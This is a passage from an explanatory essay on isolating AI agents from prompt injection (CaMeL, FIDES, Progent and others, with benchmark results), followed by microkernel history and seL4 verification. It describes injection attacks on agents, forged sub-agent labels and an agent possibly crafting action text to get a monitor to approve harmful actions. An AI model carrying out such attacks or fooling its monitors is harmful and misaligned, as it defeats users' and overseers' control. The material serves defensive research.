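A check outside the model also protects only the routes it covers, as the shell commands showed, and it may itself contain a model. Claude Code and Codex CLI can each use a model to approve or block actions. When Li and colleagues fed these monitors broken or missing replies, the products blocked the action every time, which is the safe way to fail. But the agent writes the action text that the monitor reads, and Li and colleagues did not test whether an agent could use that text to get a harmful action approved.

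A sound mechanism still needs the right policy. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege would let the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent no longer needs permission to write. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions beforehand, but an agent's permissions should change with each request. A person or program has to derive them from an informal sentence, possibly after the agent has read untrusted text.

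Deciding where to put the check is also hard. If an agent works by clicking and typing, a rule about individual clicks means very little. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser sandbox, ceLLMate, that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, where the same actions have a recognisable meaning.

### Four agents under attack

Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an agent first released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer, connects to email, calendars and messaging accounts, and gains new functions from third-party packages called skills. They also tested three related agents: IronClaw, a rewrite that emphasises security; Nanobot, which keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container that restricts file access and network connections.

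The researchers tried 16 attacks, in which the attacker could either message the agent or supply it with a skill. They ran each agent in its own virtual machine, reset the machine before every test, and used a monitor in its kernel to record whether the attacker achieved the goal. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
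|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |

NemoClaw, which puts a sandbox around the whole agent, stopped four of the five attacks on the host and on the agent's own code and settings. It also stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web pages. But all five attacks on the separation between users, or between skills, succeeded because they happen inside the sandbox. This agrees with Li and colleagues' view that a sandbox does not change the protections within an agent. Nanobot did about as well as IronClaw, but the researchers had turned on its sandboxing, which is off by default.

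In all four agents, one user could get the agent to reveal what another user had told it. All four also put trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single context that their tools share. If an agent checks a private calendar and then reads a web page, the page's text joins the calendar entries in the model's input and can influence every later step. Pirch and colleagues compare this to running programs without process isolation. They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs and defined channels for input and output. They found no deliberate attempt at this in the four agents.

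Pirch and colleagues ran their main tests on an open model, Qwen3.5, and repeated the OpenClaw and IronClaw tests on other models. With GPT-5.5, the most capable model they tried, the number of successful attacks fell from seven to six on IronClaw and from 16 to five on OpenClaw. They conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks, which is fair for IronClaw but understates the change for OpenClaw. However, they did not adapt the OpenClaw attacks to the new models, as a real attacker would. A model that refuses more often makes an agent safer but does not add a security boundary.

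Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents because they considered their environments, tools and privileges more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues' results on three coding agents suggest that the difference is smaller than Pirch and colleagues assumed, at least in the permissive modes.

### Drawn and enforced boundaries

A diagram of an agent usually shows the model, the memory, the tools and perhaps several sub-agents as separate boxes. The harness or the kernel may enforce this separation, or the boxes may only describe how the developers organised the work.

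Sub-agents with separate jobs, such as research and programming, can still have the same permissions as their parent agent. Li and colleagues tested whether a sub-agent could write outside the project folder, and in all 45 runs it could do so exactly when its parent could. Unlike OpenSSH's unprivileged child process, a sub-agent with its parent's permissions does nothing to limit what an attacker who takes it over can reach, even if it has its own context and a narrow job description.

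Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each label a sub-agent's message with the name of its sender, but they handle forged labels differently. Codex CLI let a sub-agent write a false label that looked just like a real one, Claude Code rewrote forged labels, and Gemini CLI encoded the report so that a label inside it could not pass as genuine. The parent model still receives the label as text, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether a forged label changes what the model does.

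Pirch and colleagues point out that moving functions out of the core improves security only if the functions then have fewer privileges and something mediates their access to the core. Nanobot looks like a microkernel because it keeps its core small and leaves most other functions to tools, but this structure doesn't necessarily provide the same protection. In a microkernel system, page tables keep drivers out of the kernel. Moving an agent's tool to a separate file provides no such separation if the tool still runs with the agent's full authority.

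The same test applies to Drexler's services. Suppose a company describes its email assistant as two services, one that reads messages and one that sends them. If both run under the same user account, and the reading service can save notes that the sending service loads as instructions, a hostile email can still control what the company sends. If the reading service instead runs under an account with no network access, and ordinary code passes only a date and an amount from each invoice to the sending service, the email's author can falsify those two values but cannot give the sending service any other instruction.

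## How is separation enforced around a model, and what does it buy?

The simplest boundary for an email assistant would separate the user's instructions from everyone else's text within the model's context. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as online services and identified five boundaries between parties that do not trust one another. Only the boundary inside the context has no enforcement point in current models. Several groups have therefore used ordinary software to build boundaries around the model.

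### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant built on large language models (LLMs) into three parts. The privileged model receives only trusted input, mainly the user's own words, and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other text that an attacker may have written, and it has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and carries data between the models. The design assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment.

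Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch it, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1 without showing the privileged model the text. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the reply as VAR2 and notifies the privileged model that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting anything, and the privileged model never reads it.

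Willison's design lets the controller show the privileged model a quarantined output only when the controller can check it completely. One category from a fixed list qualifies, because it cannot contain an instruction.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". A single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection, and an attacker could still use the displayed text to persuade the user to copy and paste private data somewhere. He also doubted that asking users to approve each risky action would help much, because people learn to click "OK" without reading.

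In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a further flaw, which Willison (2025) accepted in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model can plan the right steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, that model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong person, which makes it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

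### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), a system that keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter, a program that runs another program step by step. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. Willison illustrates CaMeL with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

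1. The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. The program fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends a reminder to that address. The reminder's subject and text are already in the program.
2. The interpreter fetches the email, which the policy for that tool always allows. It stores the email and records that its source is untrusted.
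3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. Because the address derives from the email, the interpreter marks it as untrusted too.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the sending tool, which allows only trusted recipients. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user to approve it.

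CaMeL calls its records "capabilities". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that they hold a value's sources and the people who may read it. Unlike the capabilities in Hardy's solution, they don't give anyone access. They are closer to labels, describing a value's history so that a policy can take it into account. The policies are ordinary Python functions that receive the requested tool call, its arguments and their records, and return "allow" or "deny" without involving a model.

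The trusted parts are the user's words, the tool descriptions, the interpreter and the policies. The privileged model must also write a correct program, although no attacker's text reaches it while it does so. The quarantined model does not need to be trusted, because an attacker who completely controls it can only choose a value of the required form.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this design in a small formal language for agents and proves a noninterference theorem in the tradition of Goguen and Meseguer. In one of its examples, an injected instruction in an email cannot change the subject or body of the outgoing message, because the planner wrote both before any data arrived. The recipient's address comes from the email and still has its untrusted label when it reaches the sending tool. The theorem covers only the formal model, so a bug in a real interpreter could still break the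 guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the core guarantee as control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if its choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch. In the reminder example, nothing in the email can make the assistant delete a file, because no line of the program deletes files.

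Without policies, CaMeL guarantees only this. Policies add limits on where data can go, and would catch the wrong address for Bob. But if an email gives a false meeting time, a policy that checks only the source cannot distinguish it from a true one. A hostile email can also corrupt its own summary. So even with good policies, the user can trust the assistant's actions more than the content that passes through them.

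Users also have to specify and maintain the policies, and they may tire of approving exceptions. In a passage Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues give this as part of the reason prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, still finds such policies hard to think through.

Separation works worst for tasks whose plan depends on untrusted data. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever Alice's email says, the privileged model can't write the program, because it doesn't know the steps and must not read the email. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents are useful partly because they pick up instructions as they work. An agent summarising a programming issue may find that the issue depends on another and decide to summarise both. They compare this to programs that load plugins while running, which operating systems and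 browsers have long struggled to secure. Prompt injection exploits the same ability to pick up instructions, so restricting it removes some legitimate uses.

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied agents that call other agents as tools, where each agent treats its caller as its user. One agent may keep an untrusted value away from its own privileged model but include it in a message to a second agent, whose privileged model treats the message as a trusted instruction. Boebert's objection to capability systems likewise relied on stored data becoming authority once someone else loaded it.

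The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and passes the records along with the data. The researchers tested it with five models, without any policies, on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of a standard benchmark. Injections succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers also built an attack that worked against three agents that each ran CaMeL, so the 0.2% average reflects the benchmark's attacks more than the size of the vulnerability.

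### Separate contexts for separate apps

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates apps, the third-party extensions that people install in a chat assistant, from one another. In an ordinary assistant, the descriptions and data of all apps share one context, so a dishonest ride-hailing app could include text that makes the model overstate a competitor's fares. Apps can also interfere with each other by accident. If an app for writing fiction tells the model to be imaginative, the model may also invent details when the user turns to an app for diagnosing symptoms.

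IsolateGPT gives each app its own instance of the model and its own context. A central component called the hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and gives it the earlier conversation it needs. If two apps have to cooperate, the hub relays requests between them in a fixed format, with the user's permission. Wu and colleagues distrust the apps but trust the hub, the model and the computer that hosts them, although they assume that prompt injection can fool the model.

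Of these designs, this one is closest to process isolation. It limits how far an attack spreads but does not separate instructions from data within one app. A hostile email could still influence the email app's own model, and the attacker could then do whatever that app can do on its own.

### Labels on everything

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Like CaMeL, FIDES tracks where data came from. But its model plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first, so FIDES labels the model's context as well as individual values.

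A label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both can read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can ask to see the contents, but doing so makes its context untrusted. Ordinary code in the loop that runs the agent checks each tool call against two main policies. A call with real consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

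FIDES also extends Willison's exception for fixed categories. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. A quarantined model answers the yes-or-no question, and the planning model reads the answer. Although the answer is untrusted, one bit is very unlikely to carry an attacker's instruction, so a policy can allow the next step. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting details, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading them.

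Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block forbidden copying of data, but not to enforce full noninterference. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about secrets the agent has read. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading anything secret.

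### Rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools, but does not track where values come from. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as a rule that allows Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary code compares every call with the list and blocks any call that no rule allows, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

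In Progent, a language model writes the first list of permissions from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injected instruction could cause the model to propose a harmful permission, so Progent compares the old and new lists using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Progent applies a change automatically if the new list allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

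Progent can handle the request to do whatever Alice's email says. Once the agent has read the email, the rule-writing model can propose the extra tools, and someone can approve them. This flexibility weakens the guarantee, because a rule that allows any message to Alice also allows one whose content an attacker has influenced. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct policies, for leaving attacks on text output unaddressed, and for an update mechanism that hostile tool results might loosen. The solver in the revised version of Progent addresses the last criticism, provided that whoever approves the wider permissions reviews them carefully.

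### Separating reasoning from action

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) separates the process that runs the model from the process that acts. The reasoning process can propose actions but cannot carry them out. A second process, the engine, contains the tools and a validator that examines each proposal. The reasoning process cannot change the validator, whose rules are part of the compiled program. Fokou cites OpenSSH's split between processes as a precedent.

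The engine is the trusted part, and Fokou assumes an attacker may control everything the model proposes. The validator applies fixed rules first and uses a classifier or another language model only for harder cases, so some of its decisions are not deterministic. The engine saves the system's state before destructive actions so that it can undo them.

| Design | What must work | What the design enforces | Enforcing code |
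|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model pattern | Controller, privileged model | Untrusted text does not reach the model that has tools | Controller |
| CaMeL | Interpreter, policies, privileged model's program | Untrusted data cannot add steps, and policies limit where it goes | Interpreter |
| IsolateGPT | Hub, model, host computer | Apps reach each other only through the hub | Hub |
| FIDES | Agent loop, labels, policies | No consequential call from an untrusted context, and no data to unauthorised readers | Agent loop |
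| Progent | Rule checker, solver, whoever approves wider rules | Only calls that the current rules allow | Checker between agent and tools |
| Parallax | Engine process | The model acts only through the validator | Validator in the engine |

These checks are all software, which can have bugs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a lower-level foundation in *AgenticOS*, a small kernel that handles only memory, scheduling and proof of what is running. A separate gateway would hold passwords and connect to outside services, so a compromised agent would have no password to steal. Shraddha Barke and colleagues, on the programming languages blog PL Perspectives, call for a standard layer around models, similar to the virtual machine that runs Java programs. They warn that a model denied one piece of data might still infer it from other data it can read.

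### What the tests found

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. An agent attempts ordinary tasks, and in attack runs its tools return some data containing an injected instruction. Researchers count the tasks the agent completes and the injections that achieve the attacker's goal.

Costa and colleagues ran 97 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, pairing each task with every injection for the same environment and averaging the results over five runs. An ordinary agent without protection let 152 injections succeed. No injections succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES when policy checks were on, but 21 succeeded against FIDES when the researchers turned the checks off. The checks therefore account for the security, and FIDES's more elaborate handling of variables is meant to let the agent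 complete tasks that the checks would otherwise block.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads during the task.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
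| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 25.4 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, which is the difference between 50.0% and 41.9% when both agents are subject to the checks. FIDES completes about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some of this loss is intended. For example, many banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or calling tools it didn't need. With o1, a model built for longer reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

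The count of zero successful injections against FIDES with checks excludes three that AgentDojo's own scoring counted, which the researchers discounted after reading the logs. They also marked a data field as untrusted whenever some AgentDojo attack used it. In a real deployment, nobody has a list of where attacks will appear, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would leave a gap in the defense.

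Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks with or without it. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

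These results came from a setting that approved every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee had no effect in that setting, so the 1.0% mostly reflects how well the model wrote the rules. With only the initial rules and no updates, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, it was zero, and only 6% of the updates needed review. Progent probably keeps more tasks working than FIDES because it enforces less, although the two groups also built and configured their agents differently.

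Later comparisons have been more favourable to CaMeL's security than to its speed and task completion. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, a defence that relies on a language model to write policies, on three of AgentDojo's environments. Across nine combinations of model and defence, AgentDojo's standard injections succeeded between 0% and 6.4% of the time, and the agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of tasks when there was no attack. For comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence completed 63.2% of the tasks, and 50.4% of the injections succeeded. The wide range in task completion suggests that the choice of model greatly affects how much an agent can do under these defences. *ToolFence* (2026) also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the data.

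Those simpler defences protect less well. One of them repeats the user's request after each tool call, so that it stays recent in the model's context. *CapLite* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, found that 969 of 7,432 injections (13.04%) still succeeded against this defence across eight models.

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version without isolation, using benchmarks that range from requests needing no app to requests needing several apps to cooperate. IsolateGPT provided the same functions on all of them and added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of the requests. Isolation between apps adds fairly little running time because each app's model can still read its own data and plan as usual.

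Fokou tested Parallax by bypassing the model and sending 280 harmful actions straight to the boundary, much as Li and colleagues did with scripted tool calls. The default settings blocked 277 of them (98.9%) with no false alarms, and the strictest settings blocked all 280. The test does not measure how much ordinary work the agent can do, and Fokou designed both the system and the test.

### Training the model instead

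The alternative is to train models to resist injected instructions, by fine-tuning them on examples to give the user's instructions priority over text from other sources. This approach needs no second model, interpreter or policies. A trained model can also read Alice's email and carry out her reasonable requests, which CaMeL's privileged model cannot. People who favour training can fairly argue that users will be tempted to turn off a defence that blocks a third of the work.

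The evidence that training helps models resist injection is quite good on standard tests. Shi and colleagues also ran AgentDojo on models with stronger built-in resistance. Without any added defence, injections succeeded 6.8% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers fine-tuned to resist injection, compared with 39.9% against GPT-4o.

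Christodorescu and colleagues' objection to making the model the kernel also applies to training, since an attacker can look for inputs on which a trained rule fails. If each attempt independently had a 6.8% chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a persistent attacker can also learn from failures, whereas benchmark attacks are fixed.

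How much this matters depends on who the attackers are and what the agent can do. A 5% failure rate may be acceptable for an assistant that reads public web pages and can only draft text, since a person will see the draft. It is much harder to accept for an agent that can make payments. A rule that blocks payments to unknown recipients is also easy to write and rarely stops legitimate ones.

Better models help both approaches. They resist more attacks and lose fewer tasks to the restrictions. FIDES improved when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL reduced task performance only modestly for the strongest models they tested. So progress in training does not make the boundary less useful, and it may reduce the number of tasks lost to it.

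The two defences also work together. With Progent added, the attack success rate fell to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B. Progent cannot block attacks that need no forbidden tool call. For example, an injected text may lead an agent to choose the attacker's product from several that the user would accept, or to put a false statement in its answer. Progent does not claim to stop either, so the model itself has to resist them.

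## What does separation cost, and what did the microkernel debate show?

Defences such as CaMeL and FIDES make an agent safer, but the agent completes fewer tasks. Operating-system designers argued for decades over a similar trade-off when deciding how much of the system should run inside the kernel. They eventually measured how much moving drivers and file systems out of the kernel slowed the system, and how much of that slowdown came from the boundary itself rather than from poor implementations of it.

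### "LINUX is obsolete"

In January 1992, Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor who had written a small microkernel-based teaching system called MINIX, posted a message titled "LINUX is obsolete" to an internet discussion group. Linus Torvalds had released Linux only months earlier, with its drivers and file systems inside the kernel. Tanenbaum called this monolithic design "a giant step back into the 1970s". He also thought Linux was too closely tied to one family of Intel processors, which he expected other designs to displace.

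Torvalds replied a day later. He agreed that microkernels were better in theory but thought MINIX was a flawed example, partly because it lacked multithreading, the ability to run several activities at once within a program. Another participant, Theodore Ts'o, also saw benefits in microkernels but pointed out that Linux was available. GNU, the free system that Tanenbaum recommended, still had no finished kernel, although its developers had started before Torvalds.

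The participants argued mostly about design, hardware and availability. They left open how much speed a microkernel has to give up.

### The price of a message

When a program on a monolithic system reads a file, the processor changes mode twice, once to enter the kernel and once to return. In a microkernel system, the program sends a message to a file server, an ordinary process that reads the file and replies. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, count four mode changes and two address-space changes for this exchange.

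The share of a processor's time that goes into these crossings is

overhead = crossings per second × cycles per crossing ÷ clock rate.

A 3 GHz processor core runs three billion cycles a second. If programs cross a boundary 100,000 times a second and each crossing takes 2,000 cycles, the crossings use 6.7% of the core's cycles. At 200 cycles each, they use 0.67%. A designer can therefore lower the overhead by crossing less often or by using fewer cycles for each crossing.

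In the microkernels of the 1980s, crossings between isolated components were slow. The best known of these microkernels was Mach, which IBM used for its Workplace OS, a project that Biggs and colleagues describe as a two-billion-dollar debacle. Many researchers concluded that microkernels were inherently slow, but Liedtke (1995) argued in *On µ-Kernel Construction* that the slowness came from how people had built them.

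Liedtke compared how long several systems took to send a one-byte message between two processes. On a 50 MHz Intel 486, a one-way message took 5,750 cycles in Mach and 250 in L3, Liedtke's own microkernel. At 1,000 messages a second, Mach would have spent 11.5% of the processor's time on messages, and L3 0.5%.

The gap came from the kernels, since both ran on the same type of processor. Liedtke found that one of Mach's simplest system calls took about 900 cycles. The two hardware instructions that enter and leave kernel mode took 107 of them, and Mach's own code took the other 800 or so. L3 needed as few as 15 cycles on top of the hardware's 107.

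A crossing can also slow down the work that follows it. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and each new activity replaces some of the previous one's data. In 1993, Bradley Chen and Brian Bershad found that programs waited longer for memory on Mach than on Ultrix, a monolithic Unix system. They suggested that faster messages would therefore help only a little.

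Liedtke reanalysed their figures and traced the extra waiting to cache misses, which occur when the data a program needs is not in the cache. If dividing the system into components had caused these misses, the components would probably have competed for the same cache slots. But such conflicts made up a smaller share of the misses on Mach than on Ultrix. Most of the extra misses occurred because the system as a whole used more data and code than the cache could hold. Liedtke ruled out the other components and concluded that Mach itself was too big. This inference by elimination assumes that the Unix server on Mach behaved much like the equivalent code in Ultrix.

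Liedtke's remedy was to keep the microkernel small by including a function only if moving it outside would make it impossible to build the required system. Memory management and drivers moved out, leaving address spaces, threads (the activities that run inside them), messages between threads, and unique identifiers.

The remedy made kernels less portable. Liedtke held that a fast microkernel has to fit its processor closely, and that even moving from the 486 to the compatible Pentium changed the algorithms in about half of the kernel's modules. For example, switching to another page table empties the cache of recent address translations on many processors, and the Pentium needed at least 864 cycles to refill it completely. Liedtke used a different feature of the Pentium to keep small address spaces side by side, so that switching between them took about 15 cycles. This method was not worthwhile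 on the 486. Tanenbaum had criticised Linux for depending on one processor family, and Liedtke recommended that microkernels depend even more closely on the processor, although only in the small part at the bottom of the system.

Heiser and Elphinstone (2016) call the roughly tenfold cut in message-passing overhead "quite remarkable" because some researchers had argued that high overhead resulted from the structure of microkernel systems.

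### Linux on top of a microkernel

Fast messages are of little use if complete systems remain slow, so Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues moved Linux onto L4, the successor to L3, in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* (1997). In the resulting system, L4Linux, the whole Linux kernel ran in user mode as a server, and programs sent it messages instead of making system calls. Härtig and colleagues wrote about 6,500 lines of new code and left the processor-independent parts of Linux unchanged, so that any difference in speed would come mainly from the microkernel.

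"The Performance of μ-Kernel-Based Systems" compared L4Linux with ordinary Linux and with MkLinux, a version of Linux that ran on a Mach-derived kernel. One variant of MkLinux ran the Linux server in user mode, and the other moved it into the kernel's address space to save time. All the systems ran on the same 133 MHz Pentium. The table gives the time taken by the shortest system call, which only returns the current process's ID number, and the peak throughput on a benchmark that simulates many users.

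| System | Cycles for the shortest system call | Jobs per minute at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 223 | 130 |
| L4Linux | 526 | 123 |
| MkLinux, server inside the kernel | 2,050 | 95 |
| MkLinux, server in user mode | 14,710 | 81 |

The shortest system call took more than twice as long on L4Linux as on Linux, but throughput fell by only 5%. Real programs spend most of their time on work other than entering the kernel, and most calls do more than return a number. If the extra 300 cycles per call were the only overhead, a 5% loss on this machine would mean about 22,000 calls a second.

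MkLinux ran somewhat faster after its developers removed the boundary between server and microkernel, but it remained much slower than L4Linux, which kept the boundary. Removing a boundary is therefore a poor substitute for making it fast to cross. Härtig and colleagues put L4Linux's typical performance penalty at 5% to 10%.

Linux developer Ingo Molnar (1997) wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that the paper was "largely misleading" because L4 was then little more than a library for passing on system calls. His criticism had some merit, because L4Linux kept all of Linux, including its drivers, in a single server, so a flaw in a driver could still expose every file that Linux managed. A system with a separate server for each driver and file system would protect more, but one request might then cross several boundaries. Härtig and colleagues measured the overhead of one well-built boundary,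 and a finer division would add more.

### A kernel with a proof

A small kernel is also easier to check, and in 1972 Anderson required that a reference monitor be small enough to check. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) went well beyond testing. They proved that the C code of a complete microkernel behaves as its specification requires, and used a computer program to check each step of the proof. The kernel, seL4, belongs to the L4 family and controls access through capabilities.

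Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification describes what each system call does. An executable specification, which they translated automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C program that runs. They proved that each lower level refines the one above it, which means it never does anything the level above does not allow.

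The method compares the two levels one step at a time. Let R relate an abstract state σ to a concrete state s when s correctly represents σ. The proof shows that if R relates σ to s, and the C program can move from s to s′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ that R relates to s′. Since this is true of every step, it is true of every run of the kernel, however long.

The proof assumes that user programs can do anything to the memory and registers they can reach, so it covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, and never lets a program take it over with a malformed argument or an overlong input.

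Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every system call. For example, a capability for a thread must always point to a real thread, even after another program has deleted objects and reused their memory. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants and had to check each one against every operation in the kernel. This helps explain why a small kernel matters for verification, since each new feature needs its own proof and can also break invariants already proved for the existing code.

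The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists 7,500 lines of verified C and 200,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into general tools. Linux had about 26 million lines when Biggs and colleagues wrote their paper. At seL4's rate of effort per line, a proof for Linux would take more than 30,000 person-years, and possibly longer because the parts of a large kernel depend on one another.

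Student projects and work on a second processor type had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144.

The 2009 proof by Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the kernel's startup code, the cache management and the hardware were all correct. It covered only a single processor core. It compared the code with the specification, so a mistake in the specification would go undetected. It also covered only the kernel, so the drivers and file servers that run above it can still have bugs.

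Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, added a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C program, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. It also added proofs that the kernel enforces access control. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the guarantee covers the binary code only on some types of processor.

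seL4 was fast despite being verified. A one-way message took 224 cycles, compared with 206 for another L4 kernel whose developers wrote the message code by hand in assembly. However, in 2009 the verified code did not yet include seL4's fast message path.

### How many Linux flaws would a microkernel have stopped?

Speed and correctness are poor measures of how much security the separation adds. Biggs and colleagues tried to quantify that gain by taking all 115 Linux kernel flaws rated "critical" in a public database by late 2017 and asking what effect each would have had in an equivalent system built on a microkernel.

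No such system existed, so they imagined one with all of Linux's functions, in which every service runs as a separate process with minimal privileges. They also imagined a bug-free application that needs a network connection, file storage and a display. Two of the researchers independently judged how each flaw would affect this application, and the third decided when they disagreed. They assumed the worst case for every flaw. They excluded three flaws for lack of information, which left 112.

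| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the microkernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but an attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A flaw in one wireless device's driver let an attacker send a packet that made the driver copy far too much data into memory. In Linux, the driver runs in the kernel, so the attacker might take over the machine. In the imagined system, the driver could do little more than communicate with the Wi-Fi server and the programs that use the device, and the application would not be affected.

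A flaw in how some Android phones handled memory pages fell into the second group, because every kernel has to manage page tables and only a proof rules out such an error. A flaw in a file system would no longer crash the kernel, but an attacker could still stop the file service. A flaw in a touchscreen driver remained critical because an attacker could use a connection available to the driver to replace the phone's start-up software, which runs before the kernel.

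Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. This is correct by their definition, but 38 of those 96 percentage points are flaws that would still let an attacker read or change data in a service that the application uses. It is more informative that a verified microkernel would eliminate 40% of the flaws, and that 57% would be either eliminated or reduced to the loss of one service.

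The application is also a best case because it encrypts what it stores and sends, so a compromised file server or network service learns little. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that most existing programs do not do this, because a program on a monolithic system gains nothing by distrusting the rest of the kernel. The study also leaves out any new flaws in the imagined system, for example in the messages between servers. Heiser helped to build seL4, and the classifications involve judgement. The results still support the general claim well, because a driver that cannot reach the kernel's memory clearly does less damage, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

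### Why Linux prevailed

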